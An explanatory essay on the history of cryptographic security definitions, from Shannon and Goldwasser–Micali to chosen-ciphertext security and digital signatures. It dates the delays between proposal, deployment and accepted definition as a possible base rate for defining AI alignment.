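# How long cryptographic primitives waited for accepted definitions, and whether this gives a base rate for AI alignment

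## What a security definition is and how its delay is dated

Cryptography is the study of methods for communicating and computing that keep working when someone tries to defeat them. Cryptographers call their basic tools primitives, and each primitive has one stated purpose. Encryption hides the content of a message, and a digital signature shows who sent it. Key exchange gives two parties a shared secret over a line that others can hear. Authenticated encryption hides a message and also exposes any tampering. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Secure multiparty computation lets several people compute a joint result from inputs that each keeps private.

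A security definition is a mathematical statement of what an attacker may do and what counts as the attacker's success. Several of these primitives went without one for years, in some cases while people were already relying on them. Rogaway (2004), in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, dates the arrival of such definitions to 1982, when Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined the privacy of encryption. Before that, the field consisted of schemes and attacks, and the only reason to trust a scheme was that clever people had failed to break it. The length of each primitive's delay depends heavily on which start and end dates are used and on what qualifies as a definition.

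### The parts of a definition

A pseudorandom generator makes a good first example because its definition is short. The generator stretches a short random string of bits, the seed, into a longer string that should look random. In 1982, Manuel Blum and Micali, and also Andrew Yao, found a way to define "look random" by treating randomness as a property of the process that produces the strings. Judging strings individually doesn't work, because a program can recognize any fixed string, however jumbled, if that string is written into it.

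The definition starts with syntax, which fixes what kind of object a scheme is. Syntactically, a pseudorandom generator is any function $G: \{0,1\}^n \to \{0,1\}^N$ with $N > n$, so its output is longer than its input. With $n = 100$ and $N = 200$, a function that outputs two hundred zeros for every seed is useless, but it still counts as a pseudorandom generator. Rogaway insists on allowing it, arguing that we must say what an object is before we can say what it should achieve.

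Next come the adversary's powers. An adversary is any algorithm, within stated limits of computing power, that tries to break a scheme; for this primitive the usual name is a distinguisher, $D$. It has a button. In game 1, each push of the button picks a fresh random seed $s$ and returns $G(s)$. In game 0, each push returns 200 truly random bits. The distinguisher may push as often as its limits allow and compute whatever it likes from the results. Its goal is to tell which game it is in, and it finishes by outputting 1 for game 1 or 0 for game 0. Its advantage is a number that scores the attempt:

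$$\mathrm{Adv}_G(D) = \Pr[D \text{ outputs } 1 \text{ in game } 1] - \Pr[D \text{ outputs } 1 \text{ in game } 0]$$

A program that guesses blindly outputs 1 equally often in both games, so its advantage is 0. An advantage of 0.9 means the generator is insecure, and one of $2^{-40}$ means the distinguisher does barely better than guessing.

One push is enough to distinguish the all-zeros generator from random. Let $D$ output 1 if the string it receives is all zeros and 0 otherwise. In game 1 it always outputs 1. In game 0 it outputs 1 only if 200 random bits are all zero, which has probability $2^{-200}$. Its advantage is therefore $1 - 2^{-200}$, which is practically 1. *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions* (Rogaway, 2012) gives the example of a generator that writes its seed out twice. Its flaw is less obvious, but it is hardly more secure. A distinguisher can check whether the two halves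 match, which happens in game 0 with probability only $2^{-100}$.

The definition has to limit an adversary's computing power, because no generator could be secure against unlimited computation. A 100-bit seed can produce at most $2^{100}$ different outputs, a tiny fraction of the $2^{200}$ possible strings. A distinguisher that ran through every seed and checked whether any produced its string would defeat any generator of this size, with an advantage of at least $1 - 2^{-100}$. At a trillion seeds a second, this search would take about 40 billion years, so it is reasonable to exclude it. Cryptographers handle these limits in two ways. The older, asymptotic approach lets the seed length $n$ grow and calls a generator secure if every polynomial-time distinguisher has negligible advantage, meaning one that eventually drops below $1/n^c$ for every constant $c$. The concrete approach, which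 Mihir Bellare and Rogaway popularized, defines only the advantage and leaves the user to decide how much computing is reasonable and how much advantage is tolerable.

Strictly speaking, a concrete definition contains no criterion for calling anything secure. If a definition needed one, much of modern cryptography would have no definitions. Rogaway argues that both versions share the idea that matters, which is a distinguisher given two kinds of string and a number measuring how well it tells them apart. He considers good definitions robust in the sense that their core survives when people elaborate them in different ways. A definition should therefore be dated by when that core appeared, however it was formulated.

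Definitions for other primitives have the same parts. *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, a standard textbook by Katz and Lindell, gives the general form: a scheme is secure if "no adversary of a specified power can achieve a specified break". The power covers what the adversary can see, request and compute, but never its strategy, because designers have a poor record of predicting how attackers will behave.

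The "specified break" is hard to define. Katz and Lindell have often asked students to define secure encryption, and the first answer is usually that no adversary can find the key. A scheme that ignores its key and sends the message unencrypted meets that definition. The next answer is that no adversary can find the message, which permits a scheme to reveal 90 percent of it. Students then propose that no adversary can find any single character, but a scheme could satisfy this and still leak whether the salary in an employment contract is above $100,000. Katz and Lindell accept the answer that no adversary can compute any function of the message from its encrypted form, but even this needs a precise formulation and a statement of the adversary's powers.

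### Definition, scheme and assumption

A scheme is a particular algorithm, or set of algorithms, with the right syntax. Examples are the all-zeros generator and RSA, the public-key system that Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published in the 1970s. A hardness assumption is a conjecture that some mathematical problem, such as recovering two large primes from their product, has no feasible solution. A definition is different from both. It can be badly suited to its purpose, but it makes no claim about the world that could turn out false.

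A typical theorem in cryptography connects the three by stating that if assumption X is true, then scheme Y meets definition Z. The usual proof is a reduction, which shows how to convert any adversary that breaks the scheme into a program that solves the supposedly hard problem. A scheme can fail without any assumption being false, as the all-zeros generator does. A fast method of factoring, however, would break RSA by making its assumption false. *What AI Cannot Solve* (Zhang, 2026) gives the steps: the public key contains $N = pq$, anyone who factors $N$ can compute $(p-1)(q-1)$, and the private key follows by simple arithmetic. Every other proof that relied on the assumption would then no longer show that its scheme is secure. The definition would remain the standard that the scheme failed to meet, and designers could look for a new scheme, based on a different assumption, that meets it.

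The events of December 2026 fit this pattern. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses "in the underlying mathematics" of some cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, but *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had already confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms in current use. The two companies urge a faster move to newer standards that rely on different mathematics, which would change the assumptions but keep the definitions. Zhang notes that existing definitions already cover AI attackers, since they quantify over every efficient algorithm, whoever or whatever devised it. AI does, however, put in doubt the hardness of the underlying problems.

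A security definition can fail by leaving out an attack that is possible in practice. Katz and Lindell describe encryption schemes that were proven secure and then used on smart cards. Attackers worked out the key by measuring how the card's power consumption fluctuated during encryption. The proof was correct and the assumption held, but the definition did not cover an adversary who could measure power. Designers could respond by extending the definition or by shielding the card. The date when a primitive was defined is therefore not a date when it was defined for every future use.

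### Two ways to start the clock and two ways to stop it

A gap is the number of years from a start event to an end event. The start is either the first proposal, which is the first open publication of the goal or of a scheme meant to achieve it, or the first deployment, which is the first documented use of such a scheme outside research. The end is either the first definition, which is the first published mathematical definition of the goal, or the accepted definition, which is the earliest one whose core later papers, textbooks or standards take as the default. Each primitive therefore has up to four gaps, and a gap is negative when the definition came before the proposal or deployment.

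Counting the delay from a primitive's proposal measures how long researchers took to define its security precisely, while counting from deployment measures how long users relied on it without such a definition. The delay can be long by one measure and short by the other.

Secret work makes it hard to date the first proposal of a primitive. The open literature on public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate privately without agreeing on a key beforehand, begins with Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman in 1976. But James Ellis had the idea earlier at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls thinking, like everybody else, that secure communication without a shared secret was obviously impossible, until he read a wartime Bell Telephone report. Its unknown author had proposed that the recipient of a telephone call add noise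 to the line and subtract it afterwards. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise, and the speakers would need no shared key because the recipient took part in the encryption.

Ellis turned this into an existence proof in January 1970. It uses three enormous public look-up tables. The recipient picks a random number $k$, uses the first table to turn it into $x$, and sends $x$ to the sender. The sender looks up $x$ and the message $p$ in the second table and sends back the result, $z$. The recipient, who alone has $k$, looks up $z$ and $k$ in the third table to get $p$. If the tables are large and jumbled enough, nobody can work backwards through them. Clifford Cocks supplied a practical version, essentially RSA, in November 1973, and Malcolm Williamson added another method in January 1974. Williamson later found what is now called Diffie–Hellman key exchange and wrote it up internally in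 August 1976.

The delay for encryption is better dated from the open publication of 1976 than from Ellis's secret proof of 1970. A definition serves a community, and Goldwasser and Micali could not have known that Ellis's proof existed when they wrote theirs. Secret discoveries also enter the record only when an agency chooses to release them, so counting them would make the measured delay depend on declassification policy as much as on intellectual history. There is some case for 1970, since able people were already thinking about the problem, and starting then would double the gap to Goldwasser and Micali's definition from six years to twelve.

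The GCHQ work does not count as a deployment either. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, Cocks explained that the agency considered building the system but concluded, correctly in his view, that it was too demanding for the computers of the time. The public learned of the work in 1997. NSA's tribute, *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*, confirms the 1997 disclosure but credits the 1973 factoring scheme to Ellis, although Ellis himself credits Cocks.

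The surviving GCHQ accounts also contain nothing that would mark the end of the delay. Williamson (1974), in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, describes the goal as passing a message "securely" without information that the two parties share and an interceptor lacks. Ellis's criterion is that the interceptor cannot find $p$. This is the students' second answer, which allows a leak of 90 percent.

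A more frequent problem is that reference lists often give only the date of the full journal version, which computer scientists usually publish years after announcing the result at a conference. Blum and Micali presented their work on pseudorandom bits in 1982 and published the journal article in 1984. For zero-knowledge proofs, the corresponding years are 1985 and 1989. Using dates from a bibliography can therefore add two to four years to a delay that may itself be no longer than that. The sensible rule is to date a definition from the earliest public version that contains its core. Whether a version does so needs checking, because versions of a paper differ, and Rogaway warns that small differences between their definitions can have a huge impact.

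People sometimes revise a definition after accepting it. Charles Rackoff found that Bellare and Rogaway's 1995 definition for key distribution was too weak for some applications because it needlessly restricted the order of the adversary's moves. Removing the restriction solved the problem. The repair kept the central test, whether the adversary can tell a real key from a random one, so it is no reason to change the definition's date.

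Encryption with a shared key is less clear-cut. Rogaway and three colleagues adapted Goldwasser and Micali's definition to it in 1997, and Rogaway remembers believing at the time that there was only one reasonable way to do so. Rogaway now prefers a formulation with extra inputs, no internal randomness and a guarantee against forgery as well as eavesdropping. Because both the syntax and the goal have changed, it seems right to treat this as the definition of another primitive, authenticated encryption, and to date its delay separately. But this is a judgement, and treating it as a corrected definition of the same primitive would give a much longer delay.

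### Recognizing acceptance

No theorem can prove that a definition captures an informal idea. Katz and Lindell compare cryptographers to Alan Turing, who had to persuade readers in the 1930s that a mathematical model of computation covered everything people would naturally call computing. Turing appealed to intuition, examples and proofs that different definitions were equivalent. Cryptographers use the same arguments and also consider whether a definition has held up over time.

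Proofs of equivalence are the most impressive of these. By the mid-1980s encryption had three rival definitions, two from Goldwasser and Micali and one from Yao, who had started from information theory. Sloan (1986), in *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems*, asked how to decide which was correct. The three were not equivalent as first published, but only because of minor technical choices. Sloan adjusted these and showed that a scheme that met any one definition then met all three. Micali, Rackoff and Sloan (1988), in *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Cryptosystems*, published the result in a journal. Sloan took the agreement as evidence that the field had found the right formalization.

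The agreement among the three definitions is good evidence about the adversary's goal but weaker evidence about its powers. All three assumed an adversary who only listens, so their agreement could not show whether eavesdropping was the right attack to worry about. Standards bodies now ask for security against stronger adversaries. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out to replace public-key systems vulnerable to quantum computers, it kept the earlier goal and asked for "semantically secure" encryption, using Goldwasser and Micali's term. But it wanted that security to hold against an adversary who can also submit encrypted messages of its own choosing and see them decrypted.

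A requirement of this kind is very strong evidence of acceptance because even engineers with no interest in theory must comply with it. *Recommendations for Key-Encapsulation Mechanisms* (Alagic, Barker and colleagues, 2025), a US government guideline for methods of sending a secret key, includes formal security experiments. It also lists secure implementation and secure deployment as separate conditions, which makes the lesson from smart cards official. Within weeks, Ericsson had cited the guideline's method for combining keys in a proposal to 3GPP, the body that writes mobile-network standards (Mattsson, 2025, *SP 800-227 is published*). The drawback of using standards as evidence is that they arrive late, in this case more than thirty years after the definition.

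Use in papers and textbooks shows up sooner. Rogaway judges a definition mainly by how many people and papers use it and whether they say interesting things with it. "Definitions are best evaluated retrospectively," Rogaway writes, using the accepted definition for block ciphers, which scramble data in fixed-size blocks, as an example. That definition lets the adversary request the encryption of any block, which most real attackers could not do. Rogaway defends it because good ciphers appear to meet it, simple proofs follow from it, and weaker, more natural definitions have not proved useful.

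Widespread use of a definition shows that a community has settled on it, which is enough to date its acceptance, but the community may not have chosen well. Rogaway, for example, attributes the early preference for asymptotic definitions to the founders' background in complexity theory, and says it helped keep theorists and practitioners apart for years. He also admits that he worked on a definition of entity authentication, in which two parties merely confirm each other's presence, largely because the problem was popular, even though he suspected it was nearly pointless.

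The accepted definition of encryption is dated to 1982, when its core appeared in public, but nobody could have known then that it would prevail. Four years later, Sloan was still asking which definition was correct. A delay measured to the date of an accepted definition therefore leaves out the years when people had the definition but did not yet know it was the right one.

Alignment is the goal that an AI system act as its designers, its users or people in general intend. There are candidate definitions of this goal, but none is generally accepted, and more than a billion people already use the systems it applies to. Cryptography has been in a similar position several times and later reached accepted definitions, so its delays might help alignment researchers estimate how long their own will last. Rogaway guessed in 2004 that definitions could do for other areas of computer science what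 they had done for cryptography, but admitted that he had no particular evidence for this.

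## Encryption, defined six years after the public-key idea

People have sent secret messages for more than two thousand years, so encryption offers a wider choice of starting dates than the other primitives. The six years run from 1976, when Diffie and Hellman published the idea of public-key encryption, to 1982, when Goldwasser and Micali defined its security. Claude Shannon had already published a mathematical definition of secure encryption in 1949. Cryptographers still teach it, but hardly anyone can meet it in practice.

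### Shannon's definition and its price

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Shannon pictured an eavesdropper who already has some idea which messages are likely. After intercepting an encrypted message, or ciphertext, the eavesdropper revises those probabilities. A system has perfect secrecy if there is never anything to revise:

$$\Pr[M = m \mid C = c] = \Pr[M = m]$$

Here $M$ is the message and $C$ is the ciphertext, and the equation must hold for every message $m$ and ciphertext $c$. The eavesdropper may have unlimited computing power. History of Information's *Claude Shannon Writes the Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* traces the work to a classified report of September 1945, but the date is 1949 if only open publication counts.

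Shannon's smallest example of a perfect cipher has two messages, "yes" and "no", and two equally likely keys. Under the first key, yes becomes 0 and no becomes 1. Under the second, these are reversed, so an eavesdropper who sees a 0 learns nothing about the message. The Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by the same number of places in the alphabet, is also perfect if the message is one letter long, but it quickly becomes less secure as the message gets longer. Shannon calculated that a scrap of English had four plausible readings after three letters, two after four, and only the true one after five.

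The Caesar cipher has only 26 keys, and Shannon proved that a perfectly secret system needs at least as many keys as there are possible messages. Every message must be able to produce every ciphertext, since otherwise some ciphertext would rule a message out. For any one message, each ciphertext requires a different key, so there must be at least as many keys as ciphertexts. There must also be at least as many ciphertexts as messages, or the recipient could not tell the messages apart. *Randomness and Secrecy* (Blömer, 2006) explains that the key must therefore be as long as the message and can encrypt only one message. Two offices that want to exchange a gigabyte in perfect secrecy must first deliver a gigabyte of random key by some other safe route. Shannon thought this worthwhile for the most sensitive correspondence, or where only a few messages were possible.

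Everyone else used shorter keys, and the definition did not distinguish good short-key ciphers from bad ones, because any cipher that encrypts a long file with a short key fails it, just as the Caesar cipher does. Shannon did have a measure for imperfect ciphers, based on how much uncertainty the eavesdropper has left, but it also assumed the eavesdropper had unlimited time. Public-key encryption cannot be perfectly secret, because someone with unlimited time could search for the private key that matches the public one. Practitioners lacked a definition that took account of how hard the eavesdropper's computation was.

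### The case against trapdoor functions

Diffie and Hellman built their idea on a trapdoor function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse without some secret information. To encrypt a message, the sender applies the function to it. RSA was the leading candidate for such a function, and its implicit standard of security was that nobody without the secret could recover the message.

Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information*, raised two objections to this standard. First, a function that is hard to reverse in general can be easy to reverse on the kinds of messages people actually send. Second, even if an attacker can't recover the whole message, part of it may leak. They compared a trapdoor function to a handkerchief over the face, which doesn't stop your mother from recognizing you or strangers from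 seeing your height and hair color.

The first objection applied even to a system with a security proof. Michael Rabin had proposed a variant of RSA that encrypts a message by squaring it modulo $N$, which means keeping only the remainder after division by a large number $N = pq$. Rabin proved that anyone who could decrypt 1 percent of the squares could also factor $N$. The reduction squares a random number and gives the result to the decrypting program. Each square has four square roots, and the square does not determine which one was chosen, so about half of the roots the program returns differ from the original number by more than a sign. The original number and any such root are enough to work out the factors.

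But English sentences, written as numbers, are an extremely small fraction of the numbers below $N$. Suppose a program can decrypt only sentences. It returns nothing when given the square of a random number, and when given the square of a sentence it returns the same sentence, which doesn't help to factor $N$. The program could therefore decrypt everyone's messages without contradicting the assumption that factoring is hard, on which Rabin's proof depends.

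For the second objection, Goldwasser and Micali used the function that takes $x$ to $g^x \bmod p$, where $p$ is a large prime and $g$ is a suitable fixed number. Recovering $x$ is believed to be hard, but its last bit is easy to find, because $x$ is even exactly when the result is a square modulo $p$, which can be tested quickly. To protect a secret bit from this kind of leak, Donald Johnson suggested putting it at a random position between 8 and 100 in a 100-bit number and using the first seven bits to record the position. But a function could be hard to reverse and still leak those seven bits along with one of the other 93, and an eavesdropper would then know the secret bit for certain one time in 93.

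In a more practical example from Blömer, a company sends its staff an encrypted email every morning with a fixed sentence followed by the day's password. A trapdoor function might protect the message as a whole but still leak the password. Don Coppersmith later found attacks on RSA that exploit repetitive messages like these.

A simpler attack works when the list of possible messages is very short. Suppose an eavesdropper knows that an RSA message is either "yes" or "no". The public key consists of two numbers, $N$ and $e$, and encryption turns a message $m$ into $m^e \bmod N$. The eavesdropper encrypts both words and checks which result matches the intercepted ciphertext. In a toy version with $N = 33$ and $e = 3$, let "yes" be 2 and "no" be 3. Their encryptions are 8 and 27, so an intercepted 27 means "no". The eavesdropper is right every time, which is the maximum advantage of 1, without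 factoring $N$ or reversing the function.

Any deterministic public-key scheme, meaning one that always encrypts a given message to the same ciphertext, is open to this attack. The 1982 paper illustrates this with the property that the encryption of $x$ is an even number. Because a deterministic scheme gives $x$ only one ciphertext, this is a property of $x$ itself, and anyone who sees the ciphertext can check it. So if security means that nobody can learn anything about the message, no trapdoor function used directly as a cipher is secure.

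Goldwasser and Micali therefore made encryption random. The recipient publishes $N = pq$ and a number $y$ that is not a square modulo $N$ but passes the quick test that would expose most non-squares. To send a 0, the sender picks a random $x$ and transmits $x^2 \bmod N$. To send a 1, the sender transmits $yx^2 \bmod N$. Someone who knows $p$ and $q$ can easily tell squares from non-squares, but this is believed to be hard for anyone else. The message "yes" now has a huge number of possible encryptions, so an attacker can't check a guess by encrypting "yes" and comparing. The drawback is that each bit of the message becomes a number as long as $N$.

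### Semantic security and indistinguishability

The 1982 paper defines security using yes-or-no questions about the message that are easy to answer for someone who can see it. If the likelier answer to such a question has probability $p$, anyone can be right with probability $p$ by always giving that answer. The system is $\varepsilon$-secure if no adversary who sees the ciphertext can be right with probability greater than $p + \varepsilon$ on any such question.

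Two years later, Goldwasser and Micali (1984), in *Probabilistic Encryption*, extended this to all functions of the message and called it semantic security. They explained it with a series of games. In the first, the adversary has to guess the value of some function $f$ of a random message without seeing anything. In the last, the adversary sees the public key, chooses the function, receives the ciphertext and then guesses. The system is secure if the adversary can do no better in the last game than in the first. To state this exactly, let $p_E$ be the chance of success for the best blind guess when the public encryption algorithm is $E$:

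$$p_E = \max_v \sum_{m:\, f_E(m) = v} \Pr(m)$$

If 60 percent of employment contracts have salaries above $100,000, for instance, and $f$ is whether this one does, then $p_E$ is 0.6. Dodis and Ruhl (1999), in *GM-Security and Semantic Security Revisited*, give a compact version of the requirement. For every distribution of messages, every choice of functions $f_E$, every family of polynomial-size circuits $A_n$ and every $c > 0$, it must be true for all sufficiently large $n$ that

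$$\Pr[A_n(E, \alpha) = f_E(m)] < \tilde{p} + n^{-c}$$

where $\alpha$ is an encryption of the random message $m$, and $\tilde{p}$ is the average of $p_E$ over the random choice of keys. A circuit here is just an adversary with a bounded amount of computing power. Dodis and Ruhl allow only functions for which someone who has the message can efficiently check a guess. The 1984 paper allowed any function, including ones that no computer could calculate.

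Goldwasser and Micali pointed out that this is a computational version of Shannon's condition. The ciphertext may contain information about the message, but the adversary cannot extract it in a feasible amount of time.

The 1984 paper also introduced a second definition, polynomial security, which is now usually called indistinguishability. It takes the yes-or-no attack on RSA and turns it into a test. Choose two messages $m_0$ and $m_1$ of equal length, toss a coin $i$, and encrypt $m_i$ to get $\alpha$. For every pair of messages, every family of polynomial-size circuits $T_n$ and every $c > 0$, it must be true for all sufficiently large $n$ that

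$$\Pr[T_n(E, m_0, m_1, \alpha) = i] < \tfrac{1}{2} + n^{-c}$$

In Goldwasser and Micali's own formulation, a second circuit takes the public key as input and searches for two messages whose encryptions the first circuit can distinguish. Such pairs may exist, as long as finding one is infeasible.

The 1982 paper does not use the term "semantic security" or present the two-message test as a definition. Someone who considers the test the core of the modern definition could reasonably date it to 1984. Blömer dates both notions to that year, almost ten years after the invention of public-key cryptography, as he notes. But 1982 seems the better date, because the paper already contains in full the definition's main idea, that a computationally limited adversary should gain nothing over blind guessing, and it gives a precise measure of the gain.

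### Why two definitions were better than one

Semantic security directly states what people want from encryption, but proving it means showing that an adversary cannot succeed for any function of the message or any distribution of messages. Indistinguishability is easier to work with, though it is less obvious why anyone should care whether an adversary can tell apart the encryptions of two messages it already knows. If the definitions are equivalent, a designer can establish that a scheme is semantically secure by proving indistinguishability.

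One direction is easy to prove. Suppose an adversary can tell encryptions of $m_0$ from encryptions of $m_1$. Let a sender choose between those two messages with equal probability, and let $f$ be the bit that identifies the choice. Guessing $f$ without the ciphertext succeeds with probability ½, and the adversary does better with it, so the scheme is not semantically secure.

The other direction takes more work, but Dodis and Ruhl found a short proof. Suppose an adversary $A$ can predict $f$ from a ciphertext with probability $\tilde{p} + \delta$. Draw two messages at random and encrypt one of them. Run $A$ on the ciphertext and compare its answer with the value of $f$ for each message. If the answer fits exactly one of them, name that message, and otherwise toss a coin. The answer fits the message that was really encrypted with probability at least $\tilde{p} + \delta$. The other message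 has nothing to do with the ciphertext, so the answer fits it with probability at most $\tilde{p}$. The chance of naming the right message works out as

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Pr[\text{fits the right one}] - \Pr[\text{fits the wrong one}]\right) \geq \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{\delta}{2}$$

Some pair of messages must match or exceed this average, so the scheme fails the two-message test. This reduction only halves the edge, whereas the less efficient original turned an edge of one in a thousand into roughly one in a million.

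Goldwasser and Micali proved the harder direction of the equivalence between their two definitions in 1984. Micali, Rackoff and Sloan proved the other direction and showed that Yao's definition was equivalent too. Sloan read this agreement as a sign that the field had got the definition right. Rogaway is sceptical of this reasoning, and argues that people construct definitions to suit the needs and habits of a community, and that cryptography's could have turned out differently. The equivalence proofs do not settle that disagreement, since all three definitions came from the same small group of complexity theorists within about two years, but the proofs did remove the practical need to choose between the definitions. In 1999 Dodis and Ruhl described Goldwasser and Micali's two notions as "still the mostly used ones today".

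### Adversaries who can decrypt

All of this assumed an adversary that the 1984 paper calls a passive line-tapper. The 1982 paper ends by listing what a more active adversary might do, such as altering messages in transit or using the recipient's decoding equipment, and says that the scheme is not secure against such attacks.

The first scheme to meet the 1982 definition fails completely against an adversary who has intercepted an encrypted bit and can get other ciphertexts decrypted, though not that one. The scheme encrypts one bit value as a square and the other as $y$ times a square, where $y$ is a public number. The adversary multiplies the intercepted ciphertext by $y$. This turns a square into $y$ times a square, and it turns $y$ times a square into $y^2$ times a square, which is itself a square, so the hidden bit flips in both cases. The new ciphertext is a different number, so the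 adversary may have it decrypted, and the secret bit is the opposite of the answer.

Goldwasser and Micali said they could prevent such attacks by making users follow a particular protocol for exchanging messages. In 1990, Naor and Yung's *Public-key Cryptosystems Provably Secure against Chosen Ciphertext Attacks* gave the first solution for ordinary public-key encryption, where the sender just sends a ciphertext. Their adversary can have any ciphertexts decrypted, but only before seeing the one to be attacked. This became known as a lunchtime attack, after the idea of someone using a colleague's computer during the lunch break. Naor and Yung started with a system that was secure against eavesdroppers and had the sender attach a zero-knowledge proof that the ciphertext was made honestly, so the recipient can reject any that wasn't.

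In 1991 Rackoff and Simon formalized a stronger attack, in which the adversary keeps access to decryption after seeing the target ciphertext. Their scheme required a trusted center and public keys for senders as well as receivers. The same year, Danny Dolev, Cynthia Dwork and Naor presented a public-key scheme that was provably secure against the stronger attack without those requirements. Lindell's *A Simpler Construction of CCA2-Secure Public-Key Encryption Under General Assumptions* uses the standard labels, CCA1 for the lunchtime attack and CCA2 for the stronger, adaptive one.

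The CCA2 definition keeps the two-message test but lets the adversary request decryptions. The adversary receives the public key, requests decryptions of any ciphertexts it chooses, and then picks two messages, $m_0$ and $m_1$. It is given an encryption $c$ of one of them and may then request the decryption of any ciphertext except $c$. For every such adversary running in polynomial time and every polynomial $q$, the probability that it identifies which message was encrypted must be at most $\tfrac{1}{2} + 1/q(k)$ once the security parameter $k$ is large enough.

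This time, not all the definitions were equivalent. In *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1998) compared two goals, privacy and non-malleability, under three kinds of attack. Non-malleability means that nobody can turn a ciphertext into another whose message is related to the original message, as in the bit-flipping trick. For each pair of definitions, they showed either that meeting one guarantees meeting the other or that a scheme could meet one and not the other. The two goals are equivalent against an adaptive adversary, but security against eavesdroppers does not guarantee security against adversaries who can decrypt.

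Many practitioners regarded an adversary with a decryption machine as purely theoretical until Daniel Bleichenbacher attacked the widely used RSA format PKCS #1 in 1998. The format adds random padding to a message before encrypting it, so it does not fail the simple yes-or-no test. But some web servers sent back a distinctive error if a decrypted message did not begin with the right bytes. Bleichenbacher took an intercepted ciphertext, multiplied it by the encryption of a chosen number, and sent the result to the server. If no error came back, the product of the message and that number had to lie within a certain range. The servers never sent back decrypted text, but each response leaked one bit about whether a decryption looked right, and about a million responses were enough to recover the message.

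The attack gave theorists a powerful argument for using the stronger definition in practice. Shoup made that argument the same year in *Why Chosen Ciphertext Security Matters*. He also discussed a new cryptosystem, devised with Ronald Cramer, that met the definition and was efficient enough to use. Later designers adopted the definition as their target. *Self Evaluation of PSEC*, an assessment of an elliptic-curve encryption scheme, equates security "in the strongest sense" with security against adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack. ML-KEM, the post-quantum standard for sending secret keys that NIST published in 2024, was also designed to resist this attack.

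### 1982 or 1991

There is a good case that the accepted definition of public-key encryption dates from 1991. The 1982 paper defined what counts as a break but did not settle what the adversary can do. NIST would reject a new general-purpose scheme that was secure only against eavesdroppers, as Goldwasser and Micali's own scheme was. The difference mattered in practice because Bleichenbacher's attack worked against systems that people were using to send credit card numbers.

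The case for dating acceptance to 1982 is that later definitions have all kept the same goal. Chosen-ciphertext security is the two-message test with the adversary also given a decryption machine, and NIST still says it wants semantically secure encryption. Textbooks teach the eavesdropping version first and treat the others as extensions of it. If we dated acceptance from the latest stronger definition, the date could keep moving, because someone can always propose a more powerful adversary, such as one who also measures a smart card's power consumption.

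On balance, 1982 is the better date, since an accepted definition is the earliest one whose core later work takes as its default. A definition that would have protected people using encryption on the internet did not come until 1991, and many of them took notice only after a successful attack seven years later.

The date of first deployment is also debatable. Racal-Milgo, a maker of communications equipment, appears to have offered RSA for exchanging keys in one of its encryption devices around 1980. Public-key encryption reached ordinary office workers in 1989 with Lotus Notes, a program for email and shared documents. The gaps, in years, are as follows:

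| Start event | To the 1982 definition | To the 1991 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Open proposal, 1976 | 6 | 15 |
| First commercial use, about 1980 | about 2 | about 11 |
| Use in office software, 1989 | −7 | 2 |

Part of the six-year gap was a wait for the definitional method itself, which arrived in the same 1982 paper.

Shared-key encryption needs separate dates. It is ancient, so measuring from the first secret writing to Shannon's 1949 definition would give a gap of thousands of years. A more informative start is 1977, when the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard, a shared-key cipher, for civilian use. The usual modern definition is the version of Goldwasser and Micali's test that Rogaway and three colleagues published in 1997, which gives a gap of 20 years. But Goldreich (2003) lists a paper he wrote with Goldwasser and Micali, presented in 1984, that already contained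 a construction of shared-key encryption secure against adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack. Counting to that paper instead gives a gap of seven years.

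## Digital signatures, defined eight years after they were proposed

Diffie and Hellman (1976) introduced both digital signatures and public-key encryption to the open literature in *New Directions in Cryptography*. They wanted an electronic replacement for the signed contract. Existing authentication methods relied on a key shared by the sender and receiver. These methods stopped outsiders from forging messages but could not settle a dispute between the two parties, since either could have produced any message. A dishonest stockbroker could forge a client's order to cover up unauthorized trading, and a client could deny having placed an order that lost money.

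Diffie and Hellman asked for a signature that anyone could recognize as authentic but only the signer could produce. In *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography*, Diffie recalls that this seemed "to demand the impossible", because a signature has to be hard to copy and anyone can copy a digital message perfectly. The solution is to make the signature depend on the message, so that it is invalid when copied onto another document.

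Diffie and Hellman suggested running a public-key system backwards. The signer applies the secret decryption function to the message, and anyone can apply the public encryption function to the result to check that it gives back the message. They also described a scheme by Leslie Lamport. For each bit of the message, the signer picks two secret random strings, applies a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse to each, and publishes the results. To sign, the signer reveals one string from each pair, depending on whether the bit is 0 or 1. In a note on *Constructing Digital Signatures from a One Way Function* (2010), Lamport recalls proposing this on the spot when Diffie described the problem in a Berkeley coffee house around 1975. The public proposal still dates from November 1976.

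Diffie and Hellman's requirement for signatures falls short of a definition because it doesn't specify whether the forger has seen other signatures or whether a signature on a meaningless message counts as a forgery. They treated encryption more carefully in the same paper, ranking attacks on ciphers from those by an eavesdropper who has only ciphertext to those by an opponent who can choose messages and see them encrypted. They recommended judging ciphers against the stronger attacks.

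### Forging an RSA signature

RSA signatures use the same public numbers as RSA encryption, $n$ and $e$, with a matching secret exponent $d$. The signature on a message $m$ is $m^d \bmod n$. Anyone can verify a signature $s$ by checking whether $s^e \bmod n$ equals $m$.

With a toy key of $n = 33$, $e = 3$ and $d = 7$, the signature on 2 is 29, the remainder when $2^7 = 128$ is divided by 33. The signature on 3 is 9, the remainder when $3^7 = 2187$ is divided by 33. A forger who has both signatures can multiply them to get 261, which leaves a remainder of 30. Since $30^3 = 27{,}000$ leaves 6, 30 is a valid signature on 6, a message the signer never saw.

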